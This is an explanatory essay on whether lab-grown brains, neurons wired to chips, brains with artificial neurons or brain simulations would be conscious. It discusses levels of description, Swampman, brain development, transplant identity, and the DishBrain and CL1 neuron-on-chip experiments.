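# Would a grown or neuron-built brain be conscious? The level of description needed to reproduce consciousness

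## The question, and what a level of description is

Whether a laboratory-grown brain would be conscious is a question for both the philosophy of mind and neuroscience. Researchers in both fields take for granted that an ordinary human brain, awake in its body, supports consciousness, but they disagree about why. Some point to the computation that the brain carries out, others to its physical structure, its living cells or its interaction with a body and a world. In a thought experiment that illustrates this disagreement, scientists grow a complete human brain from stem cells (unspecialised cells that can develop into other types), place it in a human body and connect it to that body's nerves. This brain has living neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, and roughly the same anatomy as anyone else's, but it had no infancy and holds no memories.

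Three variants change other things. In one, engineers wire living neurons into a device of their own design, so the cells are those of a brain but the layout is not. In another, surgeons replace the neurons in an ordinary person's brain with artificial parts that send and receive the same signals. In the third, a computer simulates a brain on hardware that contains nothing that looks or works like a neuron.

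| Case | Living neurons? | Organisation of an ordinary brain? | Ordinary past? | Body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grown brain in a body | Yes | Yes, if growth goes normally | No | Yes |
| Device wired from living neurons | Yes | No | No | Only if the builders add one |
| Brain with artificial neurons | No | Yes, at least in the signals between parts | Yes | Yes |
| Computer simulation of a brain | No | In the program, not in the hardware | Only as traces copied from a person | At most a simulated or robotic one |

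The column on organisation is the most ambiguous, because "organisation" can mean what a brain does as seen from the outside, the steps it takes to do it, or the physical pattern of which cell acts on which. A simulation has some of these but not others. Levels of description are a way to make the word precise.

### What it means to be conscious

This report is about phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adding that any experience counts, whether or not it is emotional. He thinks that bats probably have some experience and stones probably have none. Seth also distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. A newly grown brain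 would presumably know no language and have few skills, but this would not settle whether it felt anything.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán, Seth and colleagues, 2026) sets aside two notions related to phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as the one having the experience. On this account, a system would be phenomenally conscious even if it could feel only the difference between things going well and things going badly.

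Nobody could assess the four cases if experience had no connection to a system's other properties. Chandaria and colleagues therefore assume that there is a discoverable, lawlike mapping from the properties of a system that can be examined to the facts about its experience. They leave open why the mapping holds, which is part of what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness. Physicalists can accept the assumption, and so can dualists who believe that laws connect mind and body. It excludes some views that philosophers seriously hold, including the view that it is a brute fact whether a given arrangement of matter is a subject of experience. If that were true, a grown brain could match an ordinary one atom for atom and have no experience, and no examination would reveal it. Chandaria and colleagues don't claim to refute this view, but they set it aside because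 it would leave researchers with nothing to investigate.

### From Marr's three levels to five

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that any information-processing system can be described at three complementary levels. His computational level gives the task, such as putting a list of names in order. His algorithmic level gives the procedure, such as swapping neighbouring names until the list is in order, or sorting two halves and merging them. His implementation level gives the physical process that carries out the procedure, which might be a program running on a laptop or a person shuffling index cards. Despite its name, computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness whatever carries it out, concerns Marr's algorithmic level rather than his computational level. If two systems sort the same lists by different methods,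 a computational functionalist can still hold that one is conscious and the other isn't, even though they perform the same task.

Implementation covers a great deal. A neuron's chemistry belongs to it, and so do the layout of the circuits, the beating heart and the room in which the body stands. Chandaria and colleagues, whose own aim was to assess AI systems, rename Marr's first two levels and split the third into three. From the least detailed to the most:

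1. Behaviour. The description contains inputs and outputs and nothing in between. A grown brain and a simulation that drove identical bodies in identical ways, whatever happened to those bodies, would be the same here.
2. Computation. It adds the steps that turn inputs into outputs, with no mention of hardware. This is where computational functionalists stop.
3. Physical causal structure. It adds which physical parts act on which others. Neurons in a brain constrain one another directly and simultaneously. In a conventional computer running the same algorithm, a controller shuttles data between memory and processor on a fixed schedule.
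4. Organism. It adds whether all this activity serves a living system that has to keep itself going, by regulating its internal state and sensing its own condition.
5. Organism with environment. It adds the loop of action and perception, in which turning the head changes what the eyes receive and so guides the next movement.

Chandaria and colleagues list five levels, although coarser and finer descriptions are available without limit. They include a level only if some serious theory locates consciousness there and the level above cannot express the properties that matter in that theory. The number therefore reflects the current state of the debate, and a new theory could add a sixth. Moving from behaviour to computation adds detail about a fixed system, but moving from the organism to its environment widens the system, so the levels don't lie on a single scale of detail. They can still be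 ordered because each description contains everything in the one before it. The complete physical description, down to the state of every particle, lies beneath all five.

### Two neurons that fire alike

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with a less detailed one. It groups together detailed states that count as the same for some purpose, and tracks only which group the system is in. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the position of each molecule.

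Two neurons can fire at the same moments in response to the same signals but differ in their chemistry. For example, one may have ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane) of type X and the other of type Y. We can describe a neuron's state as a pair (*f*, *c*), where *f* is either "firing" or "silent" and *c* is either X or Y. This detailed description has four possible states. The rule *g*(*f*, *c*) = *f* drops the chemistry, giving a coarse description with two. At any moment, the two neurons are in different states under the detailed description but in the same state under the coarse one.

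Properties of one kind, A, supervene on properties of another kind, B, if there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. Firing supervenes on the pair (*f*, *c*) because two neurons with the same pair cannot differ in whether they are firing. The pair does not supervene on firing, because the pairs can differ while the firing is the same. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* points out, supervenience is only a pattern of covariation. It leaves open what explains the pattern.

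Suppose two whole brains have the same firing throughout, but one is built from X neurons and the other from Y neurons. If consciousness supervenes on the pattern of firing, either both brains are conscious or neither is, and a builder can ignore the channels. If only one is conscious, a description of the firing leaves out something that matters. Chandaria and colleagues call the coarsest description that keeps everything relevant to consciousness the critical level. Two systems that match only at a coarser level can differ in whether they feel anything. If a theory places conditions at several levels, they treat the most detailed of these as critical, though they admit that a single critical level is an idealisation.

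Whether two neurons "fire alike" depends on which inputs are counted. They may match in every recording anyone has made and still respond differently to a drug that blocks only the X channels. If the drug counts as an input, the neurons have different input-output behaviour, and their chemistry affects their firing. So an artificial neuron that faithfully copies the original at this level has to match it across all the conditions a brain meets, which is much harder than reproducing a recording. That two chemistries can produce the same firing is an example of multiple realisability, where several mechanisms can fill one role. The claim that the material never matters is much stronger, and Chandaria and colleagues warn that evidence for multiple realisability isn't by itself evidence for that claim.

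### How much a copy can leave out

If consciousness supervenes on the physical, a complete physical copy of a conscious being is conscious. The open questions are how much detail the copy can drop and what it has to be a copy of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) has a useful illustration of the second question, in which a perfect forger reproduces El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. Her canvas has the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original, because those properties supervene on a canvas's physical make-up, but it doesn't have the same painter or fetch the same price.

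Experience could be like the colours, in which case an exact copy of a brain in its present state would have it whatever the copy's origin. It could also be a little like the authorship. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) describes externalist theories, on which two physically identical subjects can differ in experience because of something outside them. Tracking theorists, for instance, hold that perceptual experience depends partly on a relation between the subject's internal states and qualities in the environment. On some versions, that relation depends on what natural selection favoured those states for. Anyone who accepts such a theory has to include surroundings, and perhaps ancestry, in a "complete" copy. The grown brain is a difficult case for these views because it has human genes and a human body but none of the ordinary past.

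Reproducing a particular person's experience may also take a much more detailed copy than producing some experience or other. Suppose the channels X and Y affected how red looks but not whether the brain had any experience. Firing would then fix whether a brain was conscious but not what its experience was like. Saad mentions theorists with a similar view, who think that functional organisation fixes the structure of experience and that a further factor, possibly a biological one, settles which of several experiences with that structure a subject has. A brain grown from someone's stem cells could therefore be conscious without being close to a copy of that person's mind, and a simulation could lack the taste of coffee and still be conscious. But any description detailed enough to fix exactly what a system experiences also fixes whether it experiences anything.

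### What is necessary and what is sufficient

A condition is sufficient for consciousness if every system that meets it is conscious, and necessary if every conscious system meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life, though they are not sufficient. Of the two best-known positions in this debate, computational functionalism asserts a sufficient condition, while biological naturalism, as Seth defines it, asserts a necessary one, that consciousness is a property of "only, but not necessarily all, living systems". A biological naturalist can therefore consistently doubt that the grown brain is conscious, because the brain is alive but may not meet other necessary conditions.

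We would learn something from either result in each of the four cases. If the grown brain is conscious, an ordinary past isn't necessary for consciousness. If the device wired from living neurons feels nothing, living neurons aren't sufficient; if it feels something, the layout of an ordinary brain isn't necessary. If a patient remains conscious after surgeons have replaced every neuron, living neurons aren't necessary. If the patient's experience disappears, whatever organisation survived the surgery wasn't sufficient.

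"Necessary" can mean required by logic or, in a weaker sense, required by the laws of nature. The laws of physics tie a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so no two metals in our world differ in one without differing in the other, though they could without contradiction under different laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain a dispute about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to conscious people but have no experience. Chalmers thinks zombies are logically possible, but it is widely agreed that the laws of our world rule them out. The weaker sense is the one that matters for the grown brain, because anyone who builds one will do so under those laws.

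Something can also be necessary for consciousness without being part of what consciousness is. A living brain soon stops working without a heart, but a mechanical pump that delivered the same blood would presumably do as well, and few people think the heartbeat is part of experience. The heart is an enabling condition, which keeps the system running, whereas a constitutive condition is part of what being conscious consists in. The question is whether living neurons are an enabling condition, like the heart, or a constitutive one. Saad describes a position he calls biological tethering, on which experience rests on a functional organisation that is not itself biological but that only a functioning brain can produce. On this view, the laws of nature make biology necessary for consciousness, though biology is in a sense incidental to it.

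Chandaria and colleagues similarly distinguish a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that fills it. If living cells matter only because nothing else can fill the role, an artificial neuron would preserve consciousness if it could somehow fill it. But if the cells themselves are part of what consciousness is, replacing them would not preserve it, even if the role were still filled. The fact that a patient loses consciousness when neurons are killed cannot decide between these views, because killing the neurons destroys the role along with the cells.

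Evidence from ordinary people runs into the same difficulty. Suppose neuroscientists found a neural state that accompanied consciousness in every human they tested. Saad gives two reasons why this would not settle what other systems need. The same people might also share a functional state that correlated with consciousness just as perfectly, and that state might be enough on its own in a system with no neurons. Or some other system might be conscious because of conditions that no human can meet, such as states of silicon. A neural state could therefore be sufficient for consciousness in every human without being necessary for it in other systems. The four cases matter because they separate the living cells, the organisation, the past and the body, which occur together in an ordinary person.

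## Whether a complete human brain, grown and implanted, would be conscious

The simplest case for answering yes treats the grown brain as a duplicate of brains that already support consciousness:

1. An ordinary human brain, awake in an ordinary body, supports consciousness.
2. The present physical make-up, activity and connections of a brain in a body fix whether it supports consciousness.
3. A grown brain, once surgeons have implanted it and it is awake, matches an ordinary brain in these respects.
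4. Therefore, the grown brain supports consciousness.

Premise 2 is that consciousness supervenes on the present physical state of a brain in its body. That state has to include activity, because a brain has almost the same wiring when it is conscious as when it is in dreamless sleep. It includes the traces left by past events, but not the events themselves.

The easier premise 2 is to accept, the harder premise 3 is to satisfy. If "matches" means atom for atom, most physicalists will accept premise 2, but no laboratory could satisfy premise 3, and even two ordinary people's brains don't match that closely. If the grown brain only has to fall within the range of healthy human brains, premise 3 looks achievable, but premise 2 must then include the claim that no difference within that range affects whether a brain is conscious. People whose brains differ in size, wiring and old injuries are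 all conscious, which is decent evidence for that claim, but they all grew in a womb and had a childhood.

### Why opposing theories agree about a duplicate

Functionalists define mental states by their roles, and an exact duplicate has states with the same roles. Identity theorists hold that an experience such as pain is a type of brain state, and the duplicate is in that state. John Searle, the philosopher who named biological naturalism, thinks neurobiological processes cause consciousness, and the same processes occur in the duplicate. Seth allows that consciousness may require more than life, but if the other requirements depend only on present physical facts, a duplicate meets every one that an ordinary person meets.

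We learn little from this agreement about which level of description matters, because an exact physical duplicate in the same surroundings matches the original at all five levels that Chandaria and colleagues list. If the implanted patient woke up and convinced every doctor that she was conscious, a computational functionalist could attribute this to the computation and a biological naturalist to the living cells, and neither would have any reason to change their mind. The case varies only the brain's origin, so it tests only theories in which that origin matters.

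Dualists, who think that experience is something over and above the physical, need an extra premise to conclude that the implanted brain would be conscious. Those who already believe that laws connect mind and body need only add that these laws apply to any brain in the right state, whatever its origin. Those who believe in individual souls need the more specific assumption that a laboratory-grown brain acquires a soul just as a brain grown in the womb does. If souls influence behaviour, an implanted brain without one might behave strangely, which would be some evidence that it lacked a soul. If they don't, it is hard to see what observation could help us tell whether the brain had one.

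### Swampman and theories that look to the past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described an extreme case of a brain without a past, in a passage that Language Log's *Retraction Watch* reprints. Lightning reduces Davidson's body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, because it has never met them, and he couldn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

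His claim was about thought and meaning, so someone could accept it and still believe that Swampman would feel a burn. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions the possibility that the replica has no mental states except phenomenal ones. To conclude that Swampman feels nothing, we need a theory that ties experience itself to history, such as the one Fred Dretske proposed in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995).

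Dretske started from measuring instruments, as McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, explains. A thermometer that stays below freezing for weeks indicates the temperature, and it also indicates that sweater sales will rise. It represents only the temperature, because that is what its makers designed it to indicate. Nobody designed the nervous system, so Dretske held that its states get their functions from natural selection or from learning. The argument about Swampman then has four steps:

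- An experience is a kind of representation, and what it is like depends on which properties it represents things as having.
- A state represents a property only if it has the function of indicating that property.
- A state in a nervous system has such a function only because of past selection or learning.
- Swampman's states have been through neither, so Swampman has no experiences.

Dretske accepted this result. McIntyre quotes him on two physically indistinguishable heads with different histories, of which "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not". In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske denies that this conflicts with materialism. Two physically indistinguishable photographs can show different people, if the people are identical twins. What a photograph is a picture of depends on its relation to something outside it, and there's nothing unphysical about that relation.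 *Intentionality and Qualia* (Lalor, 1999) also argues that a subject's local physical state does not fix the qualities of experience.

One reply is that Swampman is imaginary and therefore irrelevant. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, attributes this reply to several defenders of teleosemantics, the view that biological functions explain what mental states are about. The philosopher David Papineau defended it with a comparison to water. We can imagine a liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst but isn't H₂O, but that doesn't show that real water isn't H₂O. Papineau conceded that actual Swampmen would threaten the theory, so this reply wouldn't help much with a brain that someone might really build.

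Peters argues that creatures like Swampman have already existed. At some point, a chance mutation first gave an animal an inner state that responded to some feature of its surroundings and triggered useful behaviour. Its offspring inherited the state and behaved in the same way, but only in them did the state have a history of selection. On a theory like Dretske's, the first conscious animals therefore had a parent that behaved exactly as they did but felt nothing. Peters concludes that consciousness would then make no difference to behaviour, whereas it seems obvious that pain makes people pull their hands off hot plates.

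That inference needs more support. A match and a spark can start fires that burn alike, but it doesn't follow that the match did nothing. Similarly, experience could cause an action in the offspring that something else caused in the parent. The objection is much stronger against the original Swampman. Every physical cause inside Davidson also operates inside his replica and moves the hand in the same way, so it is unclear what experience could add. Dretske's defenders can reply that past selection explains why the brain contains any state that moves the hand. That gives the history a role in explaining the behaviour, but it isn't obvious that it gives the felt pain a role.

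Michael Tye, who also explains experience in terms of representation, proposed a compromise. On his 1998 account, which Peters quotes, an undesigned creature can still have states that represent things if it functions well where it happens to live. Swampman could then have experiences soon after leaving the swamp. Peters replies with the example of an animal that wastes energy fleeing from a harmless slithering creature. When the slithering creatures catch a disease that would kill the animal, fleeing becomes useful. On Tye's account, the inner state that makes the animal flee now represents the slithering creatures and can be conscious, although nothing in the animal's brain or behaviour has changed. Tye later accepted Dretske's verdict on Swampman.

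Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, accepts that experiences represent the world but, unlike Dretske, denies that this makes them the experiences they are. He thinks an experience could have represented something else while feeling the same, just as the string of marks "Elvis once visited Paris" could have meant something else, or nothing. He argues that conscious states are concrete, here-and-now facts with causes and effects, and that an abstract relation to properties that may not be present anywhere cannot constitute such a fact.

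If Papineau is right, Swampman doesn't undermine premise 2, even if Davidson was right about meaning. Swampman would have no memories of Davidson's friends, only states that seem like memories, but it could still see colours and feel pain. This view is easier to accept than denying that Swampman has any experience. That doesn't refute Dretske, who knew his conclusion was hard to believe and thought a better understanding of experience might make it tolerable.

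Dretske is the best-known opponent of premise 2, but even he would probably count a brain that had simply grown as conscious, because it has human ancestors and Swampman does not. He distinguishes representation that originates in the evolution of the species from representation that an individual acquires. The grown brain's visual pathways would develop under the control of human genes, so they could plausibly inherit their functions as a newborn's do. A lack of learning would not rule out experience, since Dretske says that birds, bees and human infants see movement without having the concept of movement. Any connections that engineers had arranged by hand are more doubtful, because they would owe their form to a designer's intentions, as a thermometer does.

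### What a brain needs in order to grow normally

Premise 3 is the weaker one in practice. Neither a heap of healthy human neurons nor a large piece of brain tissue is a brain. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) reports that present-day laboratory tissue lacks blood vessels, mature cells and the connections of a whole brain, among other things. A growing brain normally gets much of what it needs from the body around it.

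In an embryo, neighbouring tissues release signalling chemicals at particular times, and a cell's distance from the source helps determine what type of cell it becomes. A signal that comes too late or from the wrong side can leave a region misshapen or missing. Blood vessels have to grow in along with the tissue because oxygen can't diffuse far enough to keep a thick block of cells alive. The developing brain also needs hormones, and children who lack thyroid hormone around the time of birth can have lasting intellectual disability unless doctors treat them early.

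Activity also shapes the wiring. Before the eyes can see, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and help sort the connections from each eye into the brain. Experience then refines these connections. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of kittens closed for their first months. When they reopened the eye, few cells in the visual cortex responded to it, and the kittens were practically blind in that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for a similar time had no such effect. A period like this, when the brain needs a certain kind of input to develop normally, is called a critical period.

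However, lacking one sense changes what people can perceive without abolishing their consciousness. People blind or deaf from birth are conscious, and so are children born with dense cataracts, whose sight often stays impaired if surgeons operate late. This is some evidence that a grown brain with gaps in its early input could be conscious, but all these people still had touch, hunger, movement and contact with others. There is no comparable evidence about a human brain that developed to full size with no input at all.

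In the thought experiment, the scientists grow a complete brain and then put it in a body, but a brain needs signals from eyes, skin and organs while it is growing. They would have to implant it very early and let it finish growing in the body, or supply artificial versions of those signals in the laboratory.

Hermida, in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, concludes that the obstacles to transplanting an adult brain are technical and don't make it impossible in principle. Surgeons would need to keep the brain supplied with oxygen throughout the operation. They would also have to reconnect the spinal cord, which nobody can yet do with full recovery, and the cranial nerves, which link the brain directly to the eyes, ears and face. A grown brain would need the same nerve connections, but would be making them for the first time.

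Connections inside the brain also matter. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In a human foetus, its fibres begin to grow into the cortex itself at roughly 24 weeks of pregnancy. Many researchers who think that experience requires the cortex therefore doubt that a foetus could feel anything much earlier. Hermida cites an estimate of 18 to 25 weeks for the earliest plausible sentience, but suspects this estimate is biased towards the higher parts of the brain. Electrical activity begins in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, at about 10 weeks, and she thinks this could already bring minimal sentience. The disagreement affects how developed a grown brain would have to be to be conscious. If its thalamus never connected to its cortex, it would not be conscious on the cortical view, but it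 might be on Hermida's.

### Three outcomes of growing a brain

If growth went well, the result would resemble a newborn's brain. This is the best version of the duplicate argument, because babies have no education and few memories, yet most people now regard them as conscious. Popular Science's *If you grow a brain in a lab* raised the possibility of transplanting a grown brain into a body, and the law professor Henry Greely suggested there that rights might become a serious question once a brain showed signs of consciousness at the level of a baby. Other experts in the article were more sceptical. The ethicist Jeantine Lunshof saw no way for isolated tissue to become conscious, in particular because it has no sense organs. The lack of sense organs is a reason to doubt that a brain in a dish would be conscious, but it would not apply to an implanted brain connected to working eyes and ears.

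Growth could also go wrong and produce a malformed brain. Premise 3 would then be false, and the duplicate argument wouldn't show whether the brain was conscious. Hermida describes children born with hydranencephaly, who lack a cerebral cortex. Many of them smile when someone speaks to them, giggle in play and prefer some kinds of music to others, though doctors long assumed that they could not be conscious. Rats that lose their cortex when young behave almost normally and even play. Hermida takes the children as evidence that feeling can exist without a cortex, which she acknowledges is still a minority view among neuroscientists. A sceptic can reply that reactions like these might occur without any experience, or that the young brain has reorganised itself in a way that a grown one might not.

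Which parts are malformed therefore matters. According to Hermida, most neuroscientists agree that the regions below the cortex are necessary for basic emotional experience, but disagree about whether they are sufficient. A large, well-layered cortex without a working brainstem might then be less likely to feel anything than a crude brain with no cortex. The tissue's size, or how much it looks like an adult brain, would be a poor guide to whether it can feel.

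The third possibility is a copy of a particular adult's brain, including the memories. Growing a brain from that adult's stem cells would not produce such a copy. As Hermida points out, the connections within a brain form during development and are specific to the individual, although they follow a pattern common to the species. Identical twins, for example, have different memories despite having nearly the same genes. To copy an adult's brain, engineers would have to scan the original and build the copy connection by connection rather than grow it.

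An accurate copy would match an ordinary adult brain most closely, so it would best satisfy premise 3. But it would revive the dispute over premise 2, because its apparent memories would come from a scan and it would have learned nothing itself. Dretske's followers would have to decide whether copying a brain also passes on the functions of its states.

### Whether someone is conscious, and who it is

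An implanted brain also raises a question about identity. Suppose the body once belonged to a man whose brain was destroyed, and the stem cells came from a woman who is still alive. Is the patient who wakes up the man, the woman or somebody new? Hermida holds that in her transplant cases there is a conscious subject after each operation, and that the dispute is over who it is.

Her first case comes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Surgeons accidentally put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the patient wakes up, recognises Brown's wife and says that his name is Brown. Many philosophers conclude that Brown is a person and not an animal, since he seems to have left his animal body behind. Hermida argues that the animal has moved too, because the transplanted brain includes the parts that keep it alive. The brainstem regulates breathing, heartbeat and blood pressure, and the hypothalamus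 regulates temperature and hormones.

In the cerebrum transplant, surgeons move only the upper part of the brain, which includes the cortex and the stores of memory, and attach it to another patient's brainstem. Most philosophers have assumed the donor goes with the cerebrum. Hermida relies on the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who think the self is built up from a felt map of the body that the brainstem produces. If they are right, the recipient would experience the donor's memories from the recipient's own point of view. The donor's body, left with a brainstem but no cerebrum, could still feel hunger and pain. Hermida argues that the donor would therefore have a selfish reason to care about what happened to that body.

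Hermida devised the third case herself, and it is the closest to a grown brain. A car crash destroys a patient's whole cerebrum but spares her brainstem. Doctors regrow the cerebrum with a therapy based on the axolotl, a salamander that can regenerate large parts of its brain. The patient recovers her abilities, but she has no memory of her earlier life and has to relearn how to walk, talk and read. The new connections probably differ from the old ones, so her personality may change. Hermida thinks the patient is still the same sentient organism, because the brainstem and its basic feelings continued throughout.

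A completely grown brain replaces all of the old one, including the brainstem. By Hermida's reasoning, the man who once had the body has not survived, since a different organ now regulates it and produces its feelings. The woman who donated the cells is still in her own body and is related to the patient much as an identical twin would be, so the patient seems to be a new person.

We can decide whether the patient is conscious without accepting any of this. People who disagree about who wakes up after a cerebrum transplant can agree that someone does. The patient with the regrown cerebrum has lost every memory of her past, but that is no reason to think she feels less than she did before, so a grown brain's lack of memories isn't evidence that it feels nothing. Suppose engineers make two exact copies of one woman's brain and implant both while she is still alive. Both patients wake up insisting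 that they are her. They can't both be right, and perhaps neither is, but a patient with a headache would feel pain whether or not she is the original woman.

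## Living neurons grown outside a body

If living neurons were sufficient for consciousness, a grown brain would be conscious however badly its growth went, and so would the neurons that laboratories already keep alive on chips and in small balls of tissue. Evidence from ordinary brains strongly suggests that living neurons are not sufficient.

### Why living neurons are not sufficient

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. A few people are born without one. Doctors in China who scanned a 24-year-old woman with dizziness found fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had learned to walk and speak late and was still unsteady on her feet, but she was plainly conscious.

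Her case shows that the cerebellum isn't necessary for consciousness. Its neurons evidently aren't sufficient either, because a small injury to the upper brainstem can put someone in a coma while almost all of them stay alive. The reason may be that the cerebellum's circuits mostly work side by side and exchange few signals, whereas the cortex and thalamus constantly send signals back and forth. This difference matters a great deal in integrated information theory. The cerebellum could instead have experiences of its own that nobody can report, but that is less likely, and there is no evidence for it.

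Consciousness also comes and goes in a brain whose wiring barely changes. In deep sleep, many neurons keep firing, but large groups of them fall silent together about once a second. An anaesthetic can remove consciousness within a minute, and it returns when the drug wears off. During an absence seizure, a child stops mid-sentence, stares for several seconds and usually remembers nothing of it, while neurons across the cortex fire in a strong, regular rhythm. So even the right wiring with plenty of coordinated firing isn't enough for consciousness, because the activity must also be of the right kind.

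Researchers can test for this difference by sending a pulse into the brain and recording the response. According to Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?*, the response is complex and unpredictable in a conscious brain, and simple and regular in an unconscious one. Doctors need such tests because behaviour can mislead them. Some patients who seem to be in a vegetative state show activity in the motor areas of the brain when asked to imagine walking.

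Biological naturalists can accept all of this, because they claim only that life is necessary for consciousness. It is still unknown how much of a brain's organisation living neurons need to produce consciousness, and laboratories have begun to build systems with very little of that organisation.

### How neurons in a dish play a game

An electrode array is a chip covered in tiny metal contacts that can detect the electrical pulses of nearby neurons and deliver pulses to them. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used one to connect neurons to Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. Their system, DishBrain, runs in a loop:

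1. Culture. The researchers spread about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million cells grown from human stem cells, over a chip with some 26,000 electrodes. The cells connect to one another in a flat layer, in no layout that anyone planned.
2. Input. Eight electrodes deliver pulses. The choice of electrode encodes the ball's position relative to the paddle. The rate encodes its distance, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.
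3. Output. Every 10 milliseconds, software counts the firing in two other regions of the chip. If one region is more active the paddle moves up, and if the other is more active it moves down.
4. Feedback. After a hit, all eight electrodes deliver the same burst together for a tenth of a second. After a miss, stronger pulses arrive at random places and times for four seconds, and then the ball restarts in a random direction.

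The feedback rule comes from the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that self-organising systems act to make their inputs less surprising. If the theory is right, the neurons should settle into whatever pattern of firing avoids the random pulses. Kagan and colleagues also mention a simpler mechanism, in which predictable pulses stabilise the connections between cells and unpredictable ones disrupt them. Neither explanation requires the neurons to dislike missing the ball. That doesn't show that they feel nothing, because neuroscientists look for such mechanisms in human learning too.

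Over 399 sessions, the researchers compared the average rally length in the first 5 minutes with the average over the next 15. Both the human and the mouse cultures improved. Performance did not improve on chips without cells, in cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, or when a computer moved the paddle at random. The human cultures started worse than the chips without cells but finished better than every control.

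The test statistics (*t* = 10.44 for human cells and 6.15 for mouse cells) imply that the average improvement was about 0.9 standard deviations for human cells and 0.6 for mouse cells, measured across sessions. That is a substantial effect, but the tiny p-values overstate the certainty of the result because the sessions weren't independent. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and the 101 mouse sessions came from 9.

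In a follow-up experiment, some cultures got silence instead of random pulses after a miss, and others got no feedback at all, so the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the cultures that received the usual feedback improved during a session. Even these showed no robust learning from one day to the next and seemed to start over each time.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which many readers took to mean that the neurons feel something. Kagan and colleagues defined the word as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter from 30 researchers, objected to the paper's central claim and defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023),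 in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had intended the word to be deflationary. They pointed out that "surprise" and "belief" are also technical terms for mathematical quantities in work on the free energy principle, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

A glossary would prevent some misunderstanding, but it wouldn't make the DishBrain experiment evidence about phenomenal consciousness. In Undark's *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*, the philosopher Matthew Owen says the neurons learned only in the sense that a video app learns what someone likes to watch, or a grapevine learns to climb a trellis. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre when the paper appeared, an expert described the results as simple circuit responses. A short computer program can play Pong far better than these cultures, and few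 people think such a program feels anything. So if DishBrain is conscious, it must be because of how it produces its behaviour or what it is made of.

### Neurons that steer robots

Researchers had connected living neurons to machines long before DishBrain. Around 2000, a group led by Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi kept the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, alive outside the animal and connected it to a small wheeled robot. Light sensors on the robot stimulated the brainstem, whose activity drove the wheels. Soon afterwards, Steve Potter's laboratory used rat neurons grown on an electrode array to move a simulated animal, and in 2008 Kevin Warwick's group at the University of Reading used a similar culture to steer a robot away from walls. The lamprey experiment used neural circuits that had developed in an animal, whereas the rat cells formed new connections in a dish. Both kinds of tissue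 could produce movement, so we can't judge from the movement alone how much of a brain's organisation lies behind it.

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, now sells a version of its system called the CL1. Jacobs reports in *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* that the CL1 connects to its neurons through 59 electrodes and keeps them alive for up to six months. The company shipped the first 115 units in 2025. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes a demonstration in which about 200,000 human neurons controlled a character in a three-dimensional shooting game. The character explored corridors and fired at enemies, but it was clumsy and died often.

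It is hard to say how much the neurons contributed to this. The independent researcher Sean Cole had paired them with a standard learning algorithm, and Scientific American reports that the combination did better than the algorithm alone. R&D World quotes a note in Cole's code that the CL1 "performs NO computation" and that the models run elsewhere. The note refers to the device's own program, which only passes signals to and from the cells, so it doesn't mean that the cells contributed nothing. But the software between the neurons and the game also adapts, so it could account for some of the improvement. Replacing the neurons' signals with random pulses would test more directly what the cells add. Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026) notes that the cells can't yet produce consistent, programmable results.

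Two more demonstrations followed in October 2026. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Cortical Labs linked 15 CL1 units and found better performance and greater resilience in learning tasks. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes how neurons on a chip directed a four-legged robot towards a target on a simple map. A related study with Honda Research Institute Europe used a virtual agent on a grid. The researchers tried almost 1,300 combinations of signals over more than 4,000 hours, and their results have not yet been peer reviewed.

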